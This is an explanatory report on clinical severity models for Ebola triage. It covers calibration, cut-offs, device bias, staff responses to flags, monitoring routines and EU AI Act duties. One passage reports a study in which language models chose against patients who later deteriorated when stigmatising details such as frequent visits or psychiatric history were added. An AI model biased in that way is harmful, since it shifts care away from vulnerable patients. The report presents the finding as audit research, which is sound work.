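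EPiC uses age, bleeding, diarrhoea, breathing trouble, difficulty swallowing and the Ct value, the number of copying cycles a laboratory test needs to detect the virus. A low Ct value means a lot of virus. Age and viral load provide most of the model's predictive power. A simpler model by Colubri, Hartley and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-learning Prognostic Models from the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak*, used only those two inputs and had an AUROC of 0.77 in the Mangina children, though its predicted risks were less accurate.

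The Ct value is also the input least likely to carry over to Bundibugyo virus. All the Ct values behind EPiC come from tests for one gene of Zaire ebolavirus, a different species. A test for Bundibugyo virus must target a different genetic sequence, so the same Ct value may correspond to a different amount of virus. That amount may also be more or less dangerous than it would be with Zaire virus. Even for Zaire virus, Ct values varied between laboratories. When Genisca and colleagues put each site's values on a common scale, the AUROC in Mangina fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

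The two groups of children already differed in ways the model can't fully explain. Those in Mangina were younger (median age 5 against 10) and had lower Ct values (19.3 against 25.1), both signs of higher risk, but a smaller share died (30% against 40%). Better treatment or differences between laboratories may explain this. EPiC overestimated the children's risk of death by about ten percentage points on average.

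That error changes which cut-off a hospital should use. On the line that Genisca and colleagues fitted to the Mangina results, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 9%. A hospital that considered a missed death ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore have flagged children with a predicted risk above 20%, not 9.1%. The paper reports the errors at a cut-off of 63%, which gave the highest accuracy, a measure that gives missed deaths and false alarms equal weight.

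Adding two blood markers of tissue damage appeared to help a great deal, raising the AUROC to 0.95, but only 23 children had both results, and the researchers fitted and tested the new model on the same children. They also excluded everyone who died on the day of admission, so EPiC has never been tested on the patients who need triage most urgently.

Other Ebola scores have similar limits. *Development of a Pediatric Ebola Predictive Score, Sierra Leone* (Fitzgerald, Wing and colleagues, 2018) covers only children from one country. *Derivation and Internal Validation of a Mortality Prognostication Machine Learning Model* (Bearnot, Mbong and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated bedside blood tests but reports only internal validation. Hospitals could use these models to choose which measurements to record, but they should not copy the predicted risks.

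A model for Bundibugyo virus should be feasible, because this outbreak has had about 20 times as many patients as EPiC's development data. At a 48% death rate, a group of treatment centres would see 100 deaths among about 210 patients, enough for a first test within weeks. The obstacle is record-keeping. Médecins Sans Frontières described a "persistent failure" of disease surveillance in November, and in June medics said knowledge gaps were still hampering detection and care, according to The Straits Times' *As Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak rages, knowledge gaps still challenge response* (2026).

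### Errors that fall on some patients more than others

A model can have the right balance of errors overall and still miss too many people in one group, sometimes because of the measuring device. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests in American hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

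An oximeter that reads too high can lower a patient's severity score. Under NEWS2, whose observations PRIEST uses, an oxygen level of 91% adds three points and a level of 94% adds one. A patient whose oximeter shows 94% when the true level is 91% scores two points too few, which can put them below a cut-off of four.

Recalibration can correct much of this if nearly all patients are affected alike, as they may be in the Congo. In a hospital whose patients vary in skin tone, a single correction would leave predicted risk too low for patients with darker skin and too high for the rest. Staff can reduce the harm by taking a blood sample when a patient looks sicker than expected from the reading, or when a slightly lower reading would change the decision. As with the kidney component of SOFA, fixing the measurement is better than setting separate cut-offs by race.

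The wording of a patient's record can also change the result. Jarrett and colleagues studied this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026). They paired patients from two American emergency departments who seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three language models then chose which patient should come first, as UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes. With neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance.

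The researchers then added a single detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate, trying 18 kinds of detail across 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording turned the choice against the patient more often than neutral wording for the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

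Those results are for the worst combinations of model and hospital, and the models compared two patients at a time instead of ranking a full waiting room. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm. Lee and colleagues did report bias by sex and race, so finding no racial bias in one test doesn't show that another model is free of it. A hospital can run the same check on its own past patients by adding one detail to each record, leaving the rest unchanged, and counting how many patients who later deteriorated are no longer flagged.

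Human triage is also a poor standard of fairness. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites evidence that Black men are 41% more likely than White women to be under-triaged. Hospitals should therefore compare the model's missed cases in each group with those of their own staff.

### How staff respond to flags

A flag helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. When most flags are false, staff begin to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the cohort, alarm fatigue becomes much more likely when prevalence falls to 2% and nine flags in ten are false.

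Suppose overworked staff ignore a third of the flags at random. At 10% prevalence and the middle cut-off, they avoid 45 false alarms but miss an additional 28 severe patients, or 1.6 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Raising the cut-off to the high level instead avoids about four false alarms for each extra miss. If staff can't respond to every flag, the hospital should flag only the patients with the highest predicted risk.

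Overreliance is the opposite problem. A nurse who trusts the model may stop looking for the 15 patients it misses, so the hospital misses them too. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that nurses in a pilot study at a Jordanian hospital raised this concern. It also cites research from Lebanon in which triage systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases and languages before they were accurate enough.

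In a study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, combining triage nurses' predictions with a model's did not predict hospital admission better than the model alone. The nurses had a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 85.7%. The model had a sensitivity of 70.8% and, judging by its overall accuracy, a specificity of about 89%. The nurses and the model probably missed many of the same patients, those who looked well on arrival.

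That result is about predicting admission, where a wrong guess does little direct harm. It doesn't justify removing the nurse, who can notice that an oximeter has slipped or that a patient is too confused to answer. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (2025) accepts validated AI as support for triage but not as a replacement for a competent clinician.

Patients also override advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews tools that people use before they see a doctor, and reports under-triage of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage of 8% to 29%. In one study, 53% of the people the tool advised to seek emergency care made no emergency visit within 48 hours. In another, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. An outbreak service that assumes everyone follows its advice will overestimate both how many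 severely ill patients it brings in and how many beds false alarms take up.

Studying overrides can show whether the staff or the cut-off is wrong. If a missed case counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, staff are dismissing too many flags when more than 9.1% of the patients whose flags they dismissed become severely ill. If almost none do, the cut-off is probably too low or the predicted risks are too high.

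### A routine for operation

For every patient whom staff assess, including those they send home, the hospital should record:

- the time, each input as staff measured it, and any missing inputs
- the predicted risk, the version of the model, and the cut-off in force
- the number of free beds and the oxygen supply
- what staff decided, with a short reason if they overrode the model
- when oxygen, drugs or intensive care began
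- whether the patient became severely ill or died within 30 days, wherever that happened

An analyst needs the treatment times to tell false alarms from patients whom treatment saved.

Once a week, an analyst compares the predicted number of severe cases with the actual number, for all patients and for those near the cut-off. The analyst also reports missed cases by age, sex, ethnic group and skin tone, where the hospital records these details. Small groups will have too few severe cases in one week to support conclusions, so the analyst should combine several weeks of data first.

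Missed patients are the hardest to count. Ten of the 15 patients the model misses at the middle cut-off are among the 235 just below it, so staff should phone those 235 first, perhaps on the third and seventh days. They should also phone a random sample of the other 545 unflagged patients to find out whether the model has begun to miss a new kind of patient. Even if a sample of 100 included no severe cases, the true risk among the 545 could still be 3%, or about 16 missed patients. Matching the hospital's list against death records and admissions elsewhere covers everyone, including people who don't answer the phone.

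Conflict can make even this impossible. Cullinan reported that three Ebola patients and 1,000 contacts fled after an attack on a town in North Kivu in November. When a hospital loses track of that many people, it should treat its count of missed patients as a minimum and lean towards admitting borderline cases if it has beds.

Different decisions need different amounts of authority:

| Decision | When | Who |
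|---|---|---|
| Override one flag | A clinician judges that the model is wrong about a patient | The nurse or doctor treating the patient |
| Move the cut-off | The number of free beds crosses a line in a table agreed beforehand | The triage lead on shift |
| Recalibrate | Actual severe cases differ from predictions by more than a quarter, and chance is an unlikely explanation | A senior clinician and an analyst together |
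| Change the cost ratio | New evidence about the harm of either error | The public body that set it |
| Switch the model off | The model may be doing harm | The senior clinician on duty, alone |
| Switch it back on | It passes a test on recent patients | The senior clinician and the analyst |

Switching the model off should be easier than switching it on, because staff can go back to ordinary triage at once, while a faulty model affects every patient until somebody stops it. The limit of a quarter is a starting point, and a hospital with few severe cases may need a wider one. When the hospital changes the cut-off because of a shortage, it should tell ward doctors, who will be looking after sicker patients.

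A hospital should switch the model off when staff decisions, or simply flagging everyone or no one, would give a higher net benefit. It should also switch it off when a device or record system that supplies an important input fails, when a different pathogen begins to spread, or when the hospital can no longer track patient outcomes and so can't tell whether the model still works. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after COVID-19 changed its mix of patients and caused spurious alarms.

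### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. A points score that a nurse adds up by hand is probably outside the Act. Developers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, check their data for bias, build in automatic logging, and tell hospitals how accurate the system is, including for particular groups of patients. They must also design the system so that staff can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

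Under the EU AI Act, hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system in use, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Public hospitals must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The Act doesn't set a minimum sensitivity or a ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms, so a hospital could meet all these requirements and still choose a bad cut-off.

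These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

The Act could slow recalibration if developers don't plan for it. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the developer's legal duties, and a major change may require a new assessment. Developers can avoid much of this problem by describing in the original assessment which cut-offs hospitals may use and how they may recalibrate the model. A hospital buying a severity model should ask for that description before an outbreak, while there is still time to negotiate.
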